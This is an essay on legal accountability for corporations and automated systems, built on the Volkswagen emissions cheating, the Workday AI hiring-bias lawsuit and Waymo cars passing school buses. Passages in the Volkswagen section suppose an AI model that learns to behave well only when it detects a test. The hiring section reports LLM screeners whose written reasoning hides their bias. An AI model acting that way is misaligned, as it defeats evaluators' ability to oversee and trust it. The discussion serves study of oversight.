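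Even with the road results, regulators needed another eighteen months to get an admission from Volkswagen. Officials from the EPA and the California Air Resources Board asked the company increasingly specific questions, and its staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults. The officials then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. Managers approved a script for a meeting on 19 August 2015 that would have kept the software secret, but one employee ignored it and told the Californian officials that the cars treated emissions differently on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device in its 2-litre cars two weeks later. In early November it still denied that the 3-litre cars had any forbidden software, but Audi admitted later that month that they did.

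### What people inside the company knew

Engineers and managers in engine development knew about the cheating. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software, which came from Audi, served only to beat the test and could not go into American cars as it stood. Others objected that autumn and took it to the head of the department, who decided in November to go ahead and told the meeting, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 two senior managers told engineers to destroy a document that explained how the software worked. Some engineers objected again when colleagues proposed the steering feature, but one of those two managers approved it in April 2013.

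An outside engineering firm, IAV, also knew. It helped design and test the software, according to the US Department of Justice, and agreed to pay a $35 million penalty.

Shortly before Volkswagen's formal admission, a company lawyer made remarks that engineers understood as advice to delete their files before an order to preserve them took effect. About 40 employees deleted thousands of documents. Volkswagen later recovered many of them and interviewed hundreds of witnesses while cooperating with prosecutors.

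Knowledge of the cheating was spread across many people but not split up among them. According to the agreed facts, each of six managers knew both that the cars broke the limits and that software concealed it. In Chesterman's terms, Volkswagen was opaque because it kept secrets, not by nature, and courts have long-established remedies for secrecy. People in a company have to explain things to one another to build anything, so they leave emails, slides and memories that a prosecutor can collect. A lawyer who strikes a juror on instinct leaves no such evidence. The case is therefore better evidence that law can deal with a company that lies than that it can deal with an agent whose reasons nobody knows.

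### How a company can intend something

The American rule that made Volkswagen guilty comes from a case about rebates on sugar shipments. For most of the 1904 shipping season, the New York Central railroad's published rate for carrying sugar to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. The railroad paid back five cents of that to keep a Detroit dealer from shipping by water. Congress had banned such rebates and provided that an employee's act in the course of the job counted as the railroad's own. A jury convicted both an assistant traffic manager and the railroad, and the court fined the railroad $108,000.

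In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the railroad argued that the fine punished innocent stockholders. The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It quoted a treatise whose author reasoned that if a corporation can level mountains and run railroad cars, it can also intend to do so. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Leveling mountains to define Corporate Liability* (2017) reproduces the passage.

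This is vicarious liability applied to crime. Prosecutors can rely on the intention of an employee, rather than of the company itself, if the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. Volkswagen admitted that its employees had acted in this way.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes another approach, in which courts attribute senior officers' intentions to the company. Volkswagen might have been harder to convict that way, because the agreed facts define the guilty "supervisors" as employees below the company's Management Board. However, one of them was in charge of about 10,000 people, and a court might have considered that senior enough.

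Neither approach helps when no single employee has the guilty knowledge. For such cases, some American courts have accepted a doctrine of *collective knowledge*. The leading example is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank failed to report these withdrawals, as the law required for cash withdrawals above $10,000. The trial judge told jurors to add up what the employees knew, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another a second part and a third the rest, the bank knew the whole rule.

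The bank objected that this would convict it of a crime for having poor internal communications. The appeal judges replied that large companies divide knowledge as they divide work, so a company cannot plead innocence because no one person put the parts together. That is a good reason to make companies share information, but it stretches the meaning of "knowing", because three clerks who each know a harmless part of the facts have not chosen to break the law.

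The judge's instructions partly dealt with this difficulty. Because the crime also required wilfulness, jurors had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was also evidence of individual knowledge. One teller testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and had once deliberately not reported him because he was "a good customer". Even so, the jury acquitted McDonough and both head tellers while convicting the bank. Other courts have been more cautious about adding up employees' knowledge. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let jurors do so in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC.

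Volkswagen's prosecutors never needed to rely on collective knowledge, but they would have if the facts had been slightly different. Suppose one team had written software to recognise when a car was on rollers for an innocent reason, such as switching off a safety system that would misread wheels spinning on a stationary car. A second team, asked to reduce wear on the exhaust, might have weakened the emissions controls whenever the car was not on rollers. A third might have sent the EPA the laboratory results without knowing about either decision. The cars would have polluted just as much without anyone lying. Regulators could still have treated the software as a defeat device, but a fraud prosecution would have depended on adding together what innocent people knew. An AI developer is more like this imaginary Volkswagen than the real one, because a model's faults can result from many people's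 reasonable choices.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company's view can differ from its members' views. In *Group Agency* (2011), they treat a group as an agent if it has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them fairly consistently. Suppose three managers agree that they should launch an engine only if it is both clean enough and cheap enough. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is clean but too expensive, and the third thinks it is cheap but too dirty. Two of the three find it clean enough and two find it cheap enough, but two oppose the launch. If the company votes on each condition and follows the results, it will launch the engine even though most of its managers think it should not.

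The procedure produced the decision, so interviewing those managers one at a time would give a misleading picture of how it was made. List and Pettit argue that a group can be responsible in its own right, alongside its members, if it can understand and control the choices it faces. Holding the group responsible gives its members a reason to change the procedure. As Arbel and colleagues observe in their proposal for companies run by AI agents, companies already suit this treatment because the law deals with a company as one actor even though its parts keep changing.

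### Punishing a company and its managers

Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, supposedly asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". The law professor John Coffee borrowed the remark for the title of his 1981 article about why companies are hard to punish, "No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick".

One problem he describes is the *deterrence trap*. Suppose a company can gain $1 billion by cheating and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the company is worth only $5 billion, it cannot pay a fine that large.

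Volkswagen was rich enough to pay its criminal fine of $2.8 billion. Prosecutors started from $8.5 billion, half of the estimated loss, to allow for the risk of losing at trial. The sentencing guidelines set a range of two to four times that amount, because of factors such as the company's size, the involvement of high-level staff and the destruction of evidence. Prosecutors took about 20% off the minimum, mainly for cooperation, and gave credit for $11 billion that Volkswagen was already paying to owners and an environmental fund.

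Civil claims cost the company much more. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists another $1.5 billion in civil payments, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion for the 2-litre cars and $1 billion for the 3-litre ones. The American total was therefore about $20 billion. Volkswagen agreed to buy back up to 500,000 cars and could also offer a repair for some models. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that regulators approved one for the 2015 cars in January 2017. Because the fault had been copied into every car, engineers could design one repair for a whole model year.

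Coffee's other worry was that the people who decide to break the law are seldom the ones who pay the fine. A manager who will lose her job if an engine misses its target may risk a penalty that falls on her employer years later. The manager who approved the software in November 2006 left that post in April 2007, before any of the cars went on sale and ten years before the fine. Shareholders who knew nothing about the software bore much of the cost. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, argues that convicting companies vicariously is inconsistent with the ethical basis of criminal law, and calls for abandoning corporate criminal liability. But he objects to criminal punishment of companies, and most of what Volkswagen paid was civil.

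Prosecutors can answer Coffee's worry by charging the managers, as they partly did here. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Volkswagen, 16-CR-20394* records prison sentences of 40 months for James Liang, an engineer, and 84 months for Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan. Officers arrested Schmidt on a visit to Miami, but the other five people indicted with him lived in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

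When the Justice Department announced the charges, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates said that investigators had followed the evidence "from the showroom to the boardroom", but prosecuting senior executives proved difficult. American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, in 2018, but he stayed in Germany and denied wrongdoing. His trial there opened in September 2024 and stopped within weeks because of his health. In May 2025, almost ten years after Volkswagen's admission, a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison.

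It is hard to say whether these sentences deterred other managers, but two other parts of the outcome did not depend on deterrence. Volkswagen had to test its cars on the road with the same kind of portable equipment that had been used to expose its cheating. It also had to accept, for three years, an independent monitor who could inspect documents, interview staff and consider whether the company's pay, incentives and culture encouraged lawbreaking. The monitor had to report actual violations to prosecutors, and the company had to adopt the monitor's recommendations or propose alternatives.

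The road tests review outcomes under conditions that a car's software cannot easily detect as a test. The monitor is harder to reconcile with the hidden-motives reply, because the monitor's job was to examine how the company made decisions as well as the results. Prosecutors had caught the company lying for years and evidently would not rely on results alone.

### The people behind a legal person

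Shruti Rajagopalan argues that non-human legal persons have been governable because officials have had power over particular people. The abstract of her 2026 article, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, traces such legal persons over two thousand years, from the Roman *universitas* (a body of people with its own legal identity) to the corporation, the Hindu idol and the waqf, an Islamic endowment. She claims that all of them have worked through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent may have no such officeholder, so she proposes a registration scheme.

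The historical claim seems broadly right. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) makes the related point that declaring something a person is incoherent unless someone else can act for it. The delegation can be very loose. Ecuador lets any citizen sue on behalf of its ecosystem, though such a citizen is hardly an officeholder whom a court could punish for damage the ecosystem causes, such as a flood.

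The nearest exceptions are decentralised autonomous organisations, which run partly on computer code. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise some of them as legal entities. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that even these need human input and registration. It also cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that existing American company law would let an algorithm direct a company. If Bayern is right, the pattern Rajagopalan describes is a long-standing practice that lawyers could change without new legislation.

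The four powers were not equally effective at Volkswagen. Investigators located the people responsible and questioned many witnesses. By the time of the plea agreement, the company had dismissed six employees, suspended eight and disciplined three. Prosecution was the weakest power, because it depended on which country a manager was in. The power to question people helped a great deal, because without emails and witnesses, prosecutors might have proved that the cars were illegal but would have struggled to prove a conspiracy.

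Rajagopalan's list omits two powers that mattered at least as much. Courts could make the company pay without deciding which manager was to blame. Regulators could also refuse to certify the next year's cars, and this threat ended the long exchange of questions and excuses. A regulator could make the same threat to an AI developer if the law required a licence before release.

Several Volkswagen engineers objected to the software, and one finally told regulators about it against instructions. Relying on engineers to speak up was a slow and unreliable safeguard, because they had objected inside the company for nine years before anyone told an official. But the safeguard existed because people had to write the software deliberately, which made each of them a possible witness. An AI model could learn during training to behave well only when it detects a test, without anyone intending it. Regulators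 could still expose the model as the researchers exposed the cars, by testing it in conditions it does not recognise as a test, but there would be no meeting to investigate and no employee who knew about the behaviour and could report it.

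## Workday: judging a hiring model by its results

At 12:55 one morning, Derek Mobley applied for a customer service job at the insurer Unum, and by 1:50 he had a rejection. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, a maker of personnel software, and none had hired him. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard and closely matched the work he was already doing there on contract. Unlike the prosecutors in the Volkswagen case, who had emails and witnesses, Mobley had a list of rejections and the times some of them arrived.

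Mobley is Black, is over forty and has anxiety and depression. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. He argues that software can infer his race and age from his CV, which shows that he graduated from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, in 1995. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out these allegations. Workday denies them, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

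### Who answers for the software

Federal laws against job discrimination apply mainly to employers, and Workday said that it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could still be liable, because those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one. A firm can become an agent when employers hand it a task they would normally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the firm uses people or software. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet maker, which takes no part in the decision when an employer uses its product to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty.

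At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know it does so. The lawyer agreed that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination unless they knew. If the vendor were not liable as an agent, nobody would be liable for a deliberate act. The Bank of New England case dealt with knowledge divided among one company's clerks, and Lin's reading keeps a similar division between two companies from leaving neither liable.

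The ruling came before any evidence, so Lin had to assume that Mobley's account was true. Mobley still has to prove that employers left decisions to the software.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

Mobley's surviving federal claims are for disparate impact, which *Griggs* established and which does not require proof of motive. He has to show a significant gap between a protected group and other applicants, identify the practice he is challenging, and show that it caused the gap. He had also claimed that Workday discriminated on purpose, but Lin dismissed that claim because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended the result. Proof that Workday knew its tools disadvantaged some groups would not have saved the claim, because the Ninth Circuit requires more than awareness.

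If the plaintiffs prove a gap, the next question is whether the practice is justified. Defendants can meet the age statute's test more easily than the business-necessity rule for race, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. A defendant whose tool favours recent training might defeat an age claim on that ground, even if the tool rejects far more people over fifty.

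Lin accepted Mobley's own record as enough to let the case proceed, comparing it to a hundred similar applicants all being rejected by a single employer. His record is weak statistical evidence because whatever puts off one employer, including something lawful, will often put off the next. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) cites testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every thirteen applications. Someone with that chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offer from 100 applications, but only if the rejections were independent. The plaintiffs therefore need data on many applicants.

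### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a *collective action*, which people over forty can join by signing up. Workday objected that employers configure the software differently and can turn features off. According to midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the plaintiffs had done enough at this stage by identifying a single policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendations. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* quotes Lin as saying that the absence of a discriminatory effect at some employers would not defeat the claim if statistics could prove a net effect overall. That July, she added applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought, to the collective, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

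Workday also argued that the age statute allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held the same, but Lin disagreed in March 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks Workday's arguments were poor, but the disagreement among courts is a real danger for the plaintiffs. If a higher court sides with Workday, older applicants suing under that statute will have to prove intentional discrimination.

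In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings. The company says there is no evidence its AI scored most of those 15,000 people, and that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and that the expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

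Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two groups is the right idea, but people who joined the case because employers kept rejecting them will report rejections from both. The proportion of older applicants who got through in each group would be much better evidence.

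### Counting who gets through

Suppose 600 white and 400 Black people apply for similar jobs, and the software passes 180 of the white applicants and 88 of the Black applicants on to a recruiter. The two groups' selection rates are 30% and 22%. Under the *four-fifths rule*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for race, sex and ethnicity, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is less than 80% of the highest rate. Here the ratio is 22 ÷ 30, or 73%, so the software fails.

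A significance test measures how easily luck could have produced the gap. Overall, 26.8% of the applicants got through. If race made no difference, the gap between two groups of these sizes would typically vary by about 2.9 percentage points, its standard deviation, which is the square root of 0.268 × 0.732 × (1/600 + 1/400). The actual gap of 8 points is 2.8 standard deviations, and luck would produce a gap that big only about once in 200 times. American courts generally become suspicious at two or three standard deviations.

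The two tests can disagree, depending mostly on how many people applied:

| Applicants | White rate | Black rate | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 white, 40 Black | 30% | 22.5% | 75% | 0.8 |
| 600 white, 400 Black | 30% | 22% | 73% | 2.8 |
| 60,000 white, 40,000 Black | 30% | 29% | 97% | 3.4 |

The smallest group fails the four-fifths rule, but chance could easily explain the result. In the largest group, which passes comfortably, the gap is almost certainly real, and about 400 more Black applicants would have got through at the white rate. A vendor with hundreds of millions of applications can detect differences far too small for any one employer to notice. Whether a difference that small matters is then a legal question.

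Pooling results across employers can mislead, however. Suppose a hospital passes half of its applicants and a bank passes a tenth, whatever their race. If 400 white and 100 Black people apply to the hospital, and 200 white and 300 Black people apply to the bank, then 37% of the white applicants pass overall but only 20% of the Black applicants do. The pooled results make the software look badly biased, although neither employer's results show a racial gap. Comparing applicants for the same job first, and then combining the comparisons, avoids this problem. Lin's reasoning about net effects is sound if the plaintiffs' expert does this. Otherwise, Workday's insistence on analyzing each job separately has some merit.

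Selection rates also don't show whether the software chose the right people. A tool could pass equal shares of men and women while choosing the men carefully and the women almost at random. It could also favour older men and mark down older women, so that people over forty as a group were selected at no lower a rate than younger applicants.

### Changing one detail and asking again

Some of the gap in selection rates may reflect differences in applicants' qualifications. A tester can avoid this problem with a model by submitting the same CV twice with one detail changed. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that this can make discrimination easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person, because a manager asked what she would have done with a different applicant can only guess or lie.

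Suppose a tester takes 1,000 CVs and runs each under a name common among white Americans and again under one common among Black Americans. The model gives the same answer both times for 930 of them. Another 50 get through only with the white name, and 20 only with the Black name. If names made no difference, those 70 should split about evenly, and 50 to 20 is 3.6 standard deviations from an even split. The pass rate is three percentage points higher with the white names. If the tester instead compared 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants who all had different CVs, pass rates of 30% and 27% would be only 1.5 standard deviations apart, and a court would probably attribute the gap to chance.

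Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish the *screener*, which scores applicants, from the *trainer*, the program that produced the screener from past data. People have to choose what to predict and which data to use, so an investigator can examine those choices too. If a company trained its screener to predict managers' ratings of sales staff, the investigator can train another to predict actual sales and see whether the gap between men and women shrinks. If it does, the second screener could serve as the less discriminatory alternative that a worker needs to identify in a disparate impact case.

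*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found a choice of this kind in software that selected patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's costs, but hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 18% to 47%. The researchers needed the patients' records and the software's scores, but they did not need to know what anyone at the company had intended.

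Kleinberg and colleagues say their claim holds only if rules require companies to keep the data and the model. It is also hard for testers to decide what to change on a CV. Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) that race is not a separate trait that can be switched while the rest of a person's life stays the same. On Mobley's CV, for example, a tester who replaces his college, Morehouse, as well as his name has also changed a qualification. Changing names or colleges also wouldn't reveal that a model marks people down for gaps in employment, which may disadvantage women whatever names are on their CVs. Comparing selection rates could reveal that disadvantage, so an investigator needs both methods.

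### Language models that screen applicants

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan put different names on more than 500 CVs and used three language models to measure how well each CV matched a job description. The models significantly favoured names common among white people in 85% of the comparisons, and names common among women in only 11%. One of the disputed Workday features, Candidate Skills Match, also compares CVs with job postings, though this experiment cannot show whether it has the same bias.

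*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern when five models scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned details. The models scored women somewhat higher than men with similar experience, and scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences would change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. An auditor who compared only Black with white applicants could miss part of this pattern, because the higher scores for Black women would offset the lower scores for Black men.

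Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In simple set-ups, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias, but it stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. The bias also appeared when race could be inferred only from details such as a candidate's college. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

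An employer who read that reasoning would have found only ordinary remarks about qualifications. A judge applying *Batson* would have had much the same trouble, but counting the decisions immediately showed the bias. The researchers then found the patterns inside the open models that corresponded to race and gender and neutralised them, which no one can do with a recruiter. This usually reduced the gap to less than one point.

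The models favoured different groups in these three experiments, so a company cannot rely on research about someone else's system. It has to test the model it uses, with the instructions it gives in practice. Discrimination in favour of Black or female applicants is also unlawful, and white or male applicants could sue over it.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) also seems to weaken Workday's argument that recruiters make the decisions. In its experiment, 528 people chose job candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. A human who makes the final decision may therefore pass on the software's bias. Establishing whether this happened at Workday's customers would require evidence about those customers.

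### Opacity that someone chose

Outsiders can't do any of this counting or testing without access. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity as a principal-agent problem*, distinguish between opacity that comes from the technology and opacity that the decision-maker chooses. In their view, companies and public bodies often choose opacity for their own benefit and defend it by arguing that applicants would game a system they understood and that disclosure would give away trade secrets.

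In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another, who cannot easily see whether it is doing the job properly. Cofone and Strandburg treat those who make decisions by algorithm as agents of the public in this sense. Outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy is protecting a good system from gaming or hiding a bad one, so Cofone and Strandburg propose looking at the system's results. Large gaps between groups, or a strong tendency to make one type of error, such as rejecting good applicants rather than accepting bad ones, would create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, though the company could rebut it.

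Cofone and Strandburg argue that much of what applicants would do to game a disclosed model is harmless or useful. If applicants learn that a model rewards a first-aid certificate, some will take the course, though if they learn that it rewards the word "leadership", they will add it to their CVs and make the model less informative. Trade secrets are a more serious concern, but a court can order a company to show its model only to the other side's expert and forbid the expert to pass anything on. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that companies can usually reveal the characteristics of their training data and the main design choices without real harm, even when nobody can explain how the trained model reaches its answers.

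The Workday case supports their distinction. The disputes in November 2026 were about which employers had switched a feature on, whether it had scored a given applicant, and how old the applicants were. Answering these questions depends on what records companies keep, which a legislature can regulate, and doesn't require understanding a neural network. California, for example, has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years.

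The proposal's practical weakness is that a gap in the results can't trigger anything until someone has the results. New York City tried to solve this by requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit of selection rates by race and sex. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tool is covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

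### Harm with no outcome to count

Hiring suits outcome review unusually well because software can record whether each applicant gets through, and there are many other applicants to compare. Even in hiring, disability is harder to review this way. Few employers know which applicants have depression, and disabilities differ so much that there may be no sensible group to count. In March 2026 Lin dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint gave no reason to think the software could detect either condition. The disability statute partly addresses the difficulty of defining a group by covering a test that screens out a single disabled person, but she still has to find out that the test was the reason.

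Other harms leave no figures to compare. A model that interviews applicants might humiliate some of them and still recommend the right people. An AI agent that advises a widow on her pension might steer her towards a product that pays the agent's operator a commission, and no record would show what she would have gained from better advice. A regulator could have experts review a sample of such conversations, but they would have to judge the quality of the advice, and they would disagree about some of it.

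### Who still brings these claims

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley in 2024 but has since changed its position on disparate impact claims in general. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the hiring software guidance the EEOC cited in his support was later deleted. After the April 2025 executive order on disparate impact, the EEOC told its staff in September to close pending complaints based only on that theory. That December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

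Private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue, and some states have taken the opposite approach. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). In June 2026, Lin allowed the plaintiffs' California-law claims to proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

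The EEOC can investigate an employer and demand its records without waiting for an applicant to complain. Private plaintiffs are a poor substitute in this respect, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software scored her, let alone how it scored everyone else. Mobley sued in February 2023, and by November 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether Workday's AI had scored the people who had joined him.

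## Waymo: traffic law without a driver to punish

Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded driverless taxis passing stopped buses 19 times between 19 August and 14 November 2025. The taxis belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the signals stop, because children may be crossing the road. The videos showed what each car did and whose it was, whereas the Workday plaintiffs had trouble establishing that a machine had decided anything about them. The school district's police ticketed Waymo, which paid every ticket on time, but its cars kept passing buses.

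### A fault in every car

In December 2025, Waymo reported a software fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. This is useful when a city bus is trying to pull out. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on, even though the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm, a sign that folds out from the side, was still extended.

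Nobody at Waymo seems to have decided that its cars should pass school buses. The fault resembles the hypothetical version of the Volkswagen case, in which several teams made harmless decisions that together produced an illegal result. Waymo reported that 100% of the 3,067 affected vehicles had the defect, which would include any that had never encountered a school bus.

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then moved off too early. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

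Some Waymos probably passed school buses for reasons other than the August release. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November, so at least seven of them were not among Waymo's 12. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta schools recorded nine, in a count that starts in May 2025, three months before the release.

### Violations after the fix

On 20 November a lawyer for the school district, Austin ISD, complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. That assurance was premature, since the update did not reach the last cars until 17 November. But the fix itself may have worked. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November, so the cars in those five cases may still have been running the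 old software.

Later violations are harder to excuse. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes the district as saying Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and the company spent four hours testing two of its cars there. The district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24.

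One of these seems to have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road is undivided, with two through-lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

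Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, one of the people Waymo employs to help its cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

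The wrong answer was an ordinary human mistake, the kind vicarious liability covers. But the car had stopped correctly for a school bus until a person in another state overruled it with a one-word answer. Whether such an answer should be enough to release the car is a question about Waymo's design, and a test of the driving software in a parking lot would probably not have raised it.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March. It later added another violation, on 25 March, to the same investigation, Talk 1370 reported.

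In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, a check on whether an earlier recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose NHTSA counted 40 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September, when most cars received the August release, and 60 in the 36 or so weeks of school after the fix. Most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 60%.

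Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers. Austin's figures suggest that violations became less frequent. The district recorded about 1.5 a week in autumn 2025, then five in the two months to mid-January, and apparently two in the ten weeks after that. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Most likely, the November update removed one cause and left others, which took the company several more months to deal with.

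### What a ticket does to a person

A driver ticketed for passing a stopped school bus has to pay a fine, and she may also be ashamed, especially if she has children. If she is convicted a second time, a Texas court can suspend her licence for up to six months. She will probably remember all this the next time she sees flashing red lights, and nobody has to find out why she failed to stop the first time.

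Austin's camera tickets use only part of this. They arrive by post, like a toll bill, and the fine is $300. About 70% of offenders pay, according to FOX 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*. Even so, the district believes the tickets work. It says about 98% of the people it tickets never get a second ticket, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, contrasted these drivers with Waymo's cars, telling The Texas Tribune (2026), "The Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us."

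The 98% figure isn't enough to support Pickford's contrast. An opinion article in School Transportation News estimates that about one in 263 ordinary vehicles in the Austin area passed a school bus illegally. So few drivers get a first ticket that few would get a second even if tickets had no effect. A ticketed driver's 2% chance of a second ticket is about five times the average driver's chance of a first, presumably because some people drive worse than others or meet more buses. The fall in total violations is better evidence that tickets deter people. The district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year, and since it put new cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, it has recorded a little over 7,000.

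Comparing Waymo with one ticketed driver is also unfair, because Waymo had just over 100 cars in Austin, and they work all day. The same opinion article counts one violation for every four Waymos, a rate per vehicle 65 times that of other motorists. This ignores mileage, but even if a robotaxi drives five times as far as a private car, Waymo's rate per mile would still be about 13 times as high.

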